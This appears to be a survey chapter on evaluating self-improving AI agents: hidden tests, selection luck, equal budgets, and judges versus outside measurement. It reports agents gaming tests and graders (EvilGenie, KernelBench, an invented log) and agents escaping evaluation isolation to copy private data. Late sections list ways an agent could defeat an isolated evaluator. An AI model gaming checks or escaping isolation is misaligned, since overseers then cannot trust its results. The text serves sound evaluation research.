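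A separate compiler built by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision shows how much the choice of hidden tests matters. Its development used a different test suite, and it scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Almost all of the shortfall came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues see this as optimisation for the other suite, which contained only valid programs. But SpecBench's visible tests had no influence on this compiler, so a gap of 14.5 points can arise without optimising for them. The median gap for autonomous agents on the same task was 55 points, which is too large to explain this way.

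Showing agents more tests had mixed effects on the gap. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

### AIDE²: hidden scores decide what survives

In those experiments, the hidden score only diagnosed the problem afterwards. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, instead use it to decide which versions survive. Their system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites a research agent, a program that improves code for tasks such as training a model. Each round has four steps:

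1. An outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a rewrite of the current best version.
2. The rewritten agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, works on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering. It sees public scores and tries to raise them until it has spent a fixed amount of money on each task, including the cost of running its code.
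3. It submits one solution per task, which the system scores on private data.
4. The average private score is the agent's grade. The rewrite replaces the current best version only if its grade is higher.

With a fixed budget and a private score, a rewrite can't win by using more resources or by fitting its solutions to the public data alone. The private score made a difference, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade across three runs had beaten the current best version on the public score.

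In the eight-day main run, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human, a research agent that people at Weco had developed over two years, scored 0.749. It also served as the outer agent. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation. The grade measures first-order generalisation, which is transfer from the public data to hidden data in the same tasks. But the grade was also used to choose the winner, so the final 0.778 is partly a product of selection. One accepted change in the final agent was a patch that stopped a private scoring script from crashing on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it, but the patch could still have raised the grade without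 making the agent better at research.

Second-order generalisation is transfer to benchmarks that were not used to choose the agent. The table shows results on four such benchmarks, with standard errors; higher is better.

| Benchmark | Initial agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | AIDE_human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: algorithm contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
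| MLE-Bench: machine-learning contests | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: research code, % improvement | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: gain in forecast skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

This is much better evidence of real improvement than the grade. The final agent beat the initial one on all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The weather result comes from three runs of a single task, however. The comparison with AIDE_human is less decisive. The final agent was clearly ahead on ALE-Bench, but it led by about one standard error on MLE-Bench and practically tied on FML-Bench. The later rewrites also transferred unevenly, since only ALE-Bench shows a clear gain between versions 47 and 85.

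Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming on KernelBench, which was not among the selection tasks. They examined 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. They counted a kernel as gaming if its speedup in isolation exceeded 1.02 but it either crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup. The rate was 55% for the initial agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for the final version, compared with 39% for AIDE_human.

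With 38 pairs, the fall from 55% to 32% is nine fewer cases, and the final agent's advantage over AIDE_human is only three cases. The fall is encouraging because the grade didn't measure gaming on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a private test will score the solution and that robust approaches are preferable, which might account for some of the reduction. Repeating the test without the reminder would be a simple check. Another new safeguard, a rule against selecting lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent submitted on other tasks. If the same was true on these tasks, the rule can't explain the fall.

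All five authors work for Weco, which makes the system, and they chose the benchmarks and the comparison agent, so an independent replication would be valuable. The results cover the agents' performance on research tasks. A separate test of whether they are better at rewriting agents was inconclusive.

### Why a hidden test wears out

A hidden test can leak even if nobody ever sees its questions. Suppose it has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an agent submits a list of guesses. The agent then changes one guess at a time, and the evaluator accepts the new list only if the score rises. Each decision shows the agent the correct answer to one question. After 100 proposals, the agent has a perfect score but has learned only the answers to this test.

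Real agents rarely search this methodically, but every decision still carries some information. Seven acceptances among 99 proposals can be arranged in about 14.9 billion ways, so the decisions alone could convey up to 34 bits, as much as 34 yes-or-no answers. The outer agent in AIDE² also saw the grades, which can convey more. For a similar reason, designers of computerised exams limit how often each question appears. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) draws on that practice to argue that a test stops measuring what it should once the system being optimised can identify the test.

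*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates this leakage from two other sources of error: choosing the luckiest of several candidates, and running so many tests that one eventually gives a wrong result. Standard statistical corrections deal with those two errors, but the corrections assume that candidates don't depend on the test data. In a self-modifying system they do, because each new candidate depends on earlier decisions, which depend on the test.

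Their remedy, REUSE, tells the system only whether it promoted a candidate, and demands stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. With K candidates per round and p earlier promotions, a comparison in round t gets the error budget

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) counts the ways in which p promotions could have fallen among the earlier rounds. For α = 0.05, one candidate per round and two promotions before round 10, δ is about one in a million. Suppose the old and new versions differ on 100 test tasks. A single ordinary test at the 5% level would require the new version to win 59 of them. REUSE would require 75 if half of δ went to this test and half to estimating the size of the gain.

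Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with simpler rules in a loop where a language model adjusted a classifier for 200 rounds. They repeated the experiment 30 times with a reused test of 2,000 examples, and checked every promotion on 50,000 examples that no method had used. One simple rule, promoting the best-scoring candidate each round, made 75 false promotions out of about 390, while REUSE made none. Yet the final systems were almost equally good, with real gains of 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE. The reused test overstated the simple rule's gain by only 0.43 points, or by 0.15 when the test had 10,000 examples. In this setting, reusing the test often led to wrong decisions about individual edits but barely changed the overall result.

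Other evidence suggests that ordinary reuse of a test set can be fairly harmless. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as those that saw full scores. But the guaranteed margin of error still grows with use. In their example with 5,000 test examples and up to 50 attempts, it widens from about 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

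Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. To detect such cases, they had another model summarise each strategy in a short prompt, then gave the prompt to a fresh agent without access to the validation data. The fresh agent largely reproduced the legitimate gains but not those that came from exploiting the data. This check identified all the exploiting checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the legitimate ones.

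How quickly a test stops reflecting real ability therefore depends on what the agent can see and how strongly it optimizes for the score. Since neither is easy to know in advance, developers need at least three sets of tests: visible ones to guide the agent, hidden ones to select versions, and final ones that have no influence on the search. AIDE² had all three, with the outside benchmarks as the final set. If developers return to the search after a disappointing final result, that set has influenced the search and they need a new one.

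### When untouched tests share the same shortcut

Fresh tasks can expose a harness that suits only the tasks it trained on. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found limited transfer to held-out tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. But held-out tasks from the same benchmark may share regularities with the training tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports large gains on the test set, close to those on the search set, which would give a proxy gap near zero. It nevertheless attributes 89% of the improvement, on average, to overfitting. Some harnesses contained fixed recipes that exploited how the benchmark generates its tasks, and the most extreme no longer called the language model.

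*Bad Genius* (2026) describes this as a benchmark-wide shortcut rather than a task-specific one, and proposes keeping the held-out tasks while changing the protocol around them. A large drop in performance would show that the agent had relied on the protocol. The outside benchmarks for AIDE² provide a similar check. Each has its own tasks and scoring, so a trick that suits the selection benchmark is unlikely to work on all of them.

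## Separating improvement from luck, drift and extra compute

A hidden test can show that a gain carries over to unseen tasks, but experimenters need a separate control for each of three other possibilities: the winning version had a lucky run, its edits drifted without helping, or the old agent would have done as well with the same amount of compute.

### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose a system tries 99 edits, as many as AIDE² proposed in its main run, but none of them affects performance, and scoring noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 99 independent normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best version will look about 0.05 better than the starting agent. This apparent gain grows slowly with more search, from about 0.03 for the best of 10 versions to 0.065 for the best of 1,000.

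In real runs, some edits do help. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive how far the best of K candidates then overstates its gain. Their result simplifies to

expected overstatement = κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, e is that of the noise specific to each candidate, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. If s = 0, the formula gives the 0.05 above. If s is also 0.02, the winner appears to lead the average candidate by 0.071, and half of that lead is real. The formula assumes normal distributions and fresh test items for each decision.

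Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction on a selection set, which stayed the same throughout. With 16 items in that set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, selection scores on 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

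Some of that difference could be overfitting to the 16 items. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) isolated luck by rescoring agents on the same tasks. They took every version from 16 runs of two methods that evolve an agent's written instructions on Terminal-Bench, and gave each version eight attempts per task instead of one. The scores recorded during the runs had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the rescored changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. Since the tasks were the same, overfitting to them can't explain why the gains disappeared.

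### Fresh scores, repeated runs and cautious selection

The simplest remedy is to score the winner again. In the example with 99 useless edits, an independent second score would show no gain on average. This works only if the second score plays no part in choosing the winner. If developers rescored the top ten versions and reported the best new score, they would report a false gain of about 0.03.

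Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had not used, which added a tenth to the nominal amount of evaluation in a 16-item loop. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains researchers want to detect. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

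Rescoring one agent can't show that the method which produced it is reliable, because another run of the same search may end with a worse agent. Zeng and colleagues therefore split the variance of a reported score into evaluation noise, σ², and differences in true quality between runs, τ². To detect a true difference Δ between two methods with 80% power at the 5% level, each method needs

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

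independent runs. If the combined standard deviation is 4.1 points, detecting a difference of 3.4 points takes 23 runs per method, which matches their estimate for Terminal-Bench. They chose 3.4 points because it was the median lead over the strongest competitor in 171 results from nine papers. None of those results came with a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one run.

A third remedy is to select cautiously. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, choose the final agent by a "best-belief" score, which penalises agents with short records:

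best-belief score = the q-quantile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

where S is the number of successes, F the number of failures, and q a small probability. The Beta distribution describes which success rates are plausible after seeing the record, if every rate was equally plausible beforehand. (The formula in the paper names the cumulative distribution function, but its description calls for the inverse, the quantile.) With q = 0.05, four records compare as follows:

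| Record | Observed success rate | Best-belief score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 75 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first two agents have the same success rate, but the second has much more evidence behind it. The last two swap ranks because nine successes in ten attempts is a higher rate than 75 in 100 but gives less assurance that the agent's true success rate is high. Wang and colleagues set their quantile parameter to 1, apparently meaning the 1st percentile, which would lower the first two scores to about 0.43 and 0.69.

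Selecting by a lower bound reduces selection luck but doesn't remove it. Among 99 equally good agents, about five will have a 5th percentile above their true success rate, and the rule favours those agents. The published experiments also don't show how much the rule helps, because the systems Wang and colleagues compared differed in both how they searched and how they picked a winner.

Correcting for luck makes reports more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily produce better agents. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting edits, including one that chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half. None beat the simple rule over whole runs. They suggest that the simple rule may already be stricter than it looks, because after a version gets a lucky score, later candidates must beat that score to replace it. Sun and colleagues found that their careful rule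 prevented false promotions, but the final system was about as good as it was without the rule.

### Testing for drift

Artificial life uses the neutral shadow, in which random choice replaces selection. A similar control for agents would work like this:

1. Start from the same agent, with the same proposer and budget as the real run.
2. Keep working edits at random, at the same rate as the real run accepted them.
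3. Let the proposer read the same kinds of scores and logs as before, since withholding them could also change the quality of its proposals.
4. Repeat both versions of the run several times and score the final agents on fresh tasks.

Testing random choice over whole runs is a proposal. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on a fixed pool of candidates, and the simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine by He replaced the edits with random numbers.

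The result would also need a different interpretation from that of a neutral shadow. Mutations in artificial life are blind, whereas a language model's edits are intended to help, so an agent could improve even if the system kept edits at random. If both runs gained equally, selection would have added nothing, but the proposed edits might still have been good.

The fixed-pool experiment suggests that this could happen on Terminal-Bench. When two candidates made one attempt each, selecting by score picked the better one 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language-model judges did no better.

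Zeng and colleagues argue that good candidates were nevertheless available. In a related pool of 100, the best candidate solved 57.5% of attempts, against an average of 49.2%. But if 100 identical candidates made 160 attempts each, luck alone could give the highest scorer a lead of up to about 10 points, or less if the tasks varied in difficulty. A comparison with a control in which all candidates are equally good gives better evidence. When the best candidate is chosen separately for each task, the real pool scores 3.3 to 3.4 points higher than this control. The candidates do seem to differ, but by much less than the 8.3-point lead suggests.

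An unchanged agent is another control. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own answers and evaluated a frozen copy the same way. With one answer per problem, the frozen model appeared to learn 6 of 200 maths problems and forget 9. When they estimated the success rate on each problem from 128 answers, it appeared to learn none and forget one. They also advise measuring the rate of these false changes more than once, because one of their corrections seemed to eliminate false gains until they checked it on more pairs of frozen runs. The study changed model weights rather than a harness, but the same control works for harness edits if evaluators rerun the unmodified agent at every checkpoint.

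**Running old versions on today's tasks** shows whether the standard has changed. Suppose an agent scored 40% in January and its descendant scores 55% in June. If the January agent now scores 50%, only 5 of the 15 points are improvement over the old version. The other 10 come from easier tasks, a more lenient evaluator, an updated model or luck. Hu and Tang's 64-item check is a simple version of this test, since it scores the starting and current instructions on the same new items.

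The order of tasks can also create apparent progress. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-evaluated two methods that store lessons in a text memory as they work through a stream of tasks. With the tasks shuffled, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. A gain measured on a single fixed order is therefore weak evidence that the memory helps, and testing on several shuffled orders would be better.

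Measuring **skill retention** requires looking at individual tasks, because an average can rise while the agent loses abilities. But a single failure doesn't prove that an agent has forgotten something. Suppose an unchanged agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and it solves 40 on its first run. On its second run, it will on average fail 8 of those 40 and solve 8 of the 10 it failed before. Someone comparing the two runs would count eight lost skills and eight new ones.

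Xu and colleagues accounted for this by comparing losses after self-training with those of the frozen model. The self-trained models lost 88 to 106 of 1,163 problems and the frozen model lost 8, so most of the losses were real. However, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose problems near the model's limit, so the proportion doesn't show how often models forget in general. For an agent, one could choose tasks that an old version solves reliably over many attempts, rerun them after each round, and subtract the losses of an unchanged copy.

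None of these controls can show that a reliable gain reflects greater ability. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 cases in which reported gains exceeded 3 points. Adding a single sentence to the original instructions, often to match the grader's answer format, reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. When they repaired the evaluations that allowed such shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. The original gains were large enough to stand out from noise, but most of the improvement came from satisfying the grader.

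### Equal budgets and the option of more attempts

More search can raise a system's score even when its method is no better. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models improved agent harnesses under budgets of 24, 36 and 48 hours, and both did better with each increase. If one method gets twice the budget of another, a higher score is only weak evidence that its design is better.

A fair budget includes everything the search uses: proposals, failed edits, evaluations and any judge. Tokens work as a common unit when methods use the same models, but dollars are better when the models differ in price. Counting only evaluations leaves out much of the compute. Wang and colleagues allowed each method up to 800 task evaluations, but that cap doesn't limit how many tokens an agent uses on a task or on editing itself. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent scored 56.7% and the Darwin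 Gödel Machine's scored 53.3%, a difference of two tasks.

The same budget can also be used to let an unchanged agent try each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compared this with evolving the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a budget of five attempts or revisions per task. Without access to the tests, one attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average across three models. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 72.3%, while evolving the harness gave 67.4%. When methods could use the tests to pick a successful attempt, five independent attempts solved 82.0%, compared with 79.0% for attempts made during harness evolution.

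This comparison leaves out the savings from reusing a better harness, since developers pay for the search only once. Suppose a search costs $1,000 and produces an agent that solves a task for $1, while repeated attempts with the old agent achieve the same success rate for $3 per task. The search pays for itself after 500 tasks. But the improvement has to carry over to new tasks, and in this study the average on 34 held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

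The same study found that self-modification clearly helped in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, whose games require agents to discover the rules, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. Both versions had 2,000 game actions, but that budget does not by itself equalise the tokens spent on writing tools. Repeated attempts are therefore hard to beat on some benchmarks, but they are not an upper limit on what self-modification can achieve.

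### What remains of the gain in *Predict Before You Modify*

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) shows how much the choice of budget can matter. It extends *Hyperagents*, the system with an editable editing procedure. Before the system tests an edit, a forecasting program predicts its result on each task. If the predicted score is below the parent's, the meta agent, which proposes the edits, revises the edit once using the forecast. The system also rewrites the forecasting program and keeps a new version only if it predicts later results better.

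AUBC measures progress as the average of the best score so far over the whole budget, so finding a good agent earlier gives a higher result. All methods get the same token budget, which covers input and output tokens for editing, evaluation, forecasting and updating the forecaster. The budget is the median number of tokens used in five complete runs of the original system, which is 44.2 million for coding.

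| Coding comparison | Original *Hyperagents* | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUBC over 40 generations | 0.210 | 0.306 (46% higher) |
| Mean tokens for 40 generations | 49 million | 170 million |
| Median AUBC at 44.2 million tokens | Baseline | 10.9% higher |
| Median gain on 166 held-out tasks | 5.4 points | 13.3 points |

Over the same number of generations, the new system used about 3.4 times as many tokens as the system it was compared with. Matching tokens instead reduced its advantage from 46% to 10.9%. The held-out gains appear to come from the complete runs, so they don't show how much improvement would remain if both systems used the same number of tokens.

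It is also unclear whether the forecasts caused the remaining gain. Xie and colleagues tested a variant that revises every draft once without a forecast. At a common budget of 145.8 million tokens, median AUBC was 0.012 higher with forecasts, but the 95% interval ran from −0.063 to 0.048. An extra chance to revise might therefore explain much of the benefit. Because AUBC uses the best score so far, it also includes some selection luck, although the average quality of new coding agents rose too. None of the baselines uses the token budget for repeated attempts by the initial agent.

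### A checklist for studies

The July 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues sets out what an evaluation of a self-improving agent should specify and report. The right-hand column gives a reason for each item.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What persists between rounds | Separates a lasting change to the agent from a better answer on one task |
| Which feedback drives updates | Shows which tests have influenced the search and can no longer serve as independent evidence |
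| A fixed budget, checkpoints, and rules for accepting edits and stopping | Prevents researchers from extending a run until a lucky score appears |
| The starting score and the full learning curve | Reveals plateaus and losses that a peak score hides |
| Averages and variance over several seeds | Shows whether another run would probably give a similar result |
| Results on private or newly written tasks | Tests whether the gain depends on familiar tasks |
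| Compute, tool calls, time and human help | Allows comparisons at equal cost and shows how much of the work people did |
| Losses on previously solved tasks, rare severe failures and safety violations | Catches damage that barely affects the average |
| The judge's model, rubric and separate budget | Shows whether a score rose because the judge had more resources to examine the work |

The survey's recommended items don't include rescoring an unchanged agent at each checkpoint or giving the original agent more attempts with an equal compute budget. The list should include both, because a study could otherwise report every item and still mistake noise or extra attempts for a better agent.

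## What the judge can see and what the agent can reach

Fresh scores and equal budgets help only if the evaluator can tell whether the agent succeeded. An in-band evaluator reads only what the agent wrote, such as its summary, code or log. An out-of-band evaluator checks the outside world through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a sales database.

A test suite can be used for in-band or out-of-band evaluation. The evaluation is in-band if the agent runs the tests and a judge reads the agent's log, and an invented log like the Darwin Gödel Machine's could then pass. Out-of-band evaluation has a separate machine run the tests and store the results where the agent can't change them.

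### The ceiling on a judge that only reads

Let x be everything a judge reads about an edit, and let Y be 1 if the edit helped and 0 if it didn't. A judge has no way to treat two edits differently if x is the same for both. The highest accuracy that any judge can reach is therefore

E[ max( P(Y = 1 | x), P(Y = 0 | x) ) ].

Suppose 100 edits to a website look equally promising before anyone tests them, but 60 would raise sales and 40 would lower them. The best a judge can do is accept them all and be right about 60. A more capable judge might spot a clue, such as a broken link, or know more about how customers usually behave. Once a judge has used all the available information, more intelligence can't raise its accuracy, but measuring sales can.

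This argument doesn't show how low the ceiling is in practice, or how close current judges come to it.

### The sign-up page experiment

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested the effect of what the judge can see. The study began with a real web service where an agent worked unattended for six weeks and judged its own progress. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated because each produced new analysis, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. A single case without a control can't establish the cause, so Park and Choi built an experiment.

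An agent edits a website's landing page, marketing text and sign-up steps to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator in a separate container calculates the number of sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it has a clear call to action (such as a "sign up" button), page size, the number of sign-up steps and text length. The simulated visitors stay the same throughout a run, so a change in sign-ups can't be due to chance.

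In each cycle the agent proposes an edit and a gate accepts or rejects it. Accepted edits go live. The system undoes rejected ones and gives the agent a reason. Park and Choi compared three gates:

- Self-report accepts an edit if the agent changed some files and explained why.
- The strong judge is a more capable model than the agent. It reads the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions are to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make the page heavier.
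- Outside measurement accepts an edit only if simulated sign-ups rise, and tells the agent the figures.

Each of the three gates had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them. By coincidence, every gate faced the same mix over its three runs: ten edits without a gain and eight real improvements. The counts below are derived from the published rates. The sign-up figures are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3.

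| | Self-report | Strong judge | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted edits without a gain | 10 (56%) | 4 (44%) | 0 |
| Real improvements rejected, out of 8 | 0 | 3 (38%) | 0 |
| Highest sign-ups reached | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Sign-ups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

With the self-report gate, the site ended 19% below its best result. In one run, for example, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, wrote a better headline with a clear call to action, and then removed a verification step. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer testimonials and an email box to the landing page. Standard marketing advice recommends both, but every addition lowered sign-ups, and the run ended at 91.

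The strong judge accepted a new banner and list of benefits as a clean change, but sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it suspected broken links. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but nothing it read showed how much page size affected these visitors.

The judge accepted nine edits, and the four that brought no gain all made the site worse. But nine acceptances are too few to show how well the judge could tell good edits from bad ones. Picking nine of the same 18 edits at random would include five without a gain on average, and would do at least as well as the judge about a third of the time. Park and Choi also tested only one judge model, and they never showed it the measured results of earlier edits. Adding that condition would be useful, because if the judge improved after seeing past results, that would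 be strong evidence that missing facts caused its errors.

The outside gate uses the same number that defines an error, so it can't accept a harmful edit or let the site decline. The zeros in the last column therefore follow from the setup and are not findings. Park and Choi acknowledge this and base their argument on the errors of the other two gates.

The outside gate might also have helped by giving the agent useful figures. In three further runs, Park and Choi showed the agent only the gate's verdicts. Sign-ups ended at an average of 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the figures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the gate's decisions, though three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect of the extra information.

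Two independent researchers ran this pilot with one agent model and one simulated world. The simulator's settings determine how often a sensible-looking edit backfires, so the error rates would change if, for example, testimonials attracted visitors. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly. They cite research on online experiments where, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the target metric. This makes the direction of the result credible but is little help in estimating its size.

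They also changed their registered definition of an error, which counted only accepted edits that left sign-ups exactly unchanged. By that definition all three gates have an error rate of zero, because the bad edits lowered sign-ups. The new definition is more sensible, but the change is another reason to treat the result as exploratory.

The simulator returns sign-up figures immediately and without noise, whereas real figures are noisy and arrive late. On a real site, a gate that accepted only edits with an immediate rise in sign-ups would often reject good ones.

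An agent can also game a metric even when it can't falsify the measurements. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted the extra sign-ups as progress, but the strong judge reasonably objected that the change would only add unverified accounts. An out-of-band evaluator with a poorly chosen metric would approve such changes every time.

### Testing the barrier before every run

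An evaluator is out-of-band only if the agent really can't reach it. Park and Choi tested this instead of relying on the container settings:

1. They put the agent and the simulator on separate networks with no route between them. The two containers share only the folder with the website's files, which the simulator can read but not change.
2. The simulator's container serves a secret string. Before each run, the trusted host computer fetches the string, which confirms that the server is working.
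3. The agent's container tries to fetch the same string from the exact address, and the program checks that the agent can't read the simulator's records from its own file system. If either route works, the run doesn't start.
4. In every cycle, the program searches the agent's output and files for the string and stops the experiment if it appears. It never appeared.

Without the second step, a failed request from the agent might only mean that the server was down.

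Park and Choi's checks cover the routes they thought to test, and they name others that remain open. An agent could place a link in the shared folder that points the simulator to a different file, or hide instructions to the judge in the website's text. Over a long run, it could also work out the simulator's settings from the reported figures, much as a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use.

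Isolation can fail against capable agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to isolate them and copied some private evaluation data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked the company hosting the data mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

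### When the evidence is in the code

In-band evaluation works much better when the agent's output contains the evidence. Park and Choi showed this with a control task in which the website had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Every gate received the list. The strong judge now accepted every edit that met a further requirement and rejected all the others. With self-report, half the accepted edits still brought no gain, because that gate never checked the list.

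The control rules out the simplest objection, that the judge was too weak to evaluate anything. But it doesn't hold difficulty constant, because checking a list of five items is easier than predicting what visitors will do.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports more favourable results for model judges. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that made it easy to game the tests. The agents could read most of the tests, write the expected answers into their programs, or edit the script that ran the tests. The judge, GPT-5, saw the problem and the final program. On the 145 problems with clear specifications and valid tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming.

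That record rests on very few cases. Gabor and colleagues found 12 cases of gaming among 308 submissions from two agents, and their figures imply that only four or five came from the clear problems. They also checked only a sample of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so some gaming may have been missed.

Hidden tests added little to the judge. They failed some honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual input. They also passed three programs by Claude Code that used a shortcut instead of a general solution, because the benchmark's tests didn't cover the cases where the shortcut would fail.

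These results are compatible with those of Park and Choi, because the two judges answered different questions. Anyone who reads a program can find a table of expected answers in it, but a website's code doesn't contain its visitors' reactions. Park and Choi reconcile the findings this way, and the judge's mistakes in *EvilGenie* support their explanation. In both cases that GPT-5 missed, the problem had a faulty test, and the agent had written a program to satisfy that test against the problem's instructions. Gabor and colleagues suggest that these programs may have looked like honest mistakes to the judge, which never saw the tests.

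Evidence can also be available to the judge but hard to find. Gabor and colleagues warn that judges may do worse on larger codebases, and point to *ImpossibleBench*, where judges were much less accurate on SWE-bench than on short programming problems. A better judge could help there, because the evidence is already in the material it reads. But even a judge that detects all gaming can show only that a score was not gamed, and evaluators still have to measure whether the agent has improved.

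### Accepting edits without benchmark scores

If defects are visible in an agent's code, a system might improve the agent by reading that code, without scoring each new version on tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built such a system, called ELITE. It runs for ten generations, each with four steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a specific weakness and a way to fix it.
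2. The agent carries out each proposal separately, starting from the same parent. Fixed scripts discard any version that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or changes files that are off limits.
3. The agent compares the remaining versions, studies the most promising changes in full, and writes one new version that combines those that work together.
4. The scripts check the combined version again, with short trial runs of its main functions. If it fails, the parent stays in place.

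In one generation, one version of the command-line tool reported whether a command had failed, and another could read very long output without hanging. The combined tool did both. In a small test, it returned all 100,000 lines of output along with the correct error code.

Task scores don't influence these decisions, so Ren and colleagues could use ordinary benchmarks as an outside test afterwards. They compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which both used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. All three started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores for the evolved agents are averages over three runs.

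| | Initial agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task evaluations during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Cost of the search | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE's Pro result is more impressive than its rank, because the other two systems had selected their agents on those same 60 tasks. ELITE had not, so its gain can't come from picking versions that happened to score well on them. The developers may still have tuned the method itself, since seven proposals per generation gave the best average of the four settings they report.

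Overfitting probably explains part of why the other two systems gained so little outside Pro compared with their gains on it. But ELITE also gained 16 points more on Pro than on Verified without having seen a Pro score, so some of the difference must come from the benchmarks themselves.

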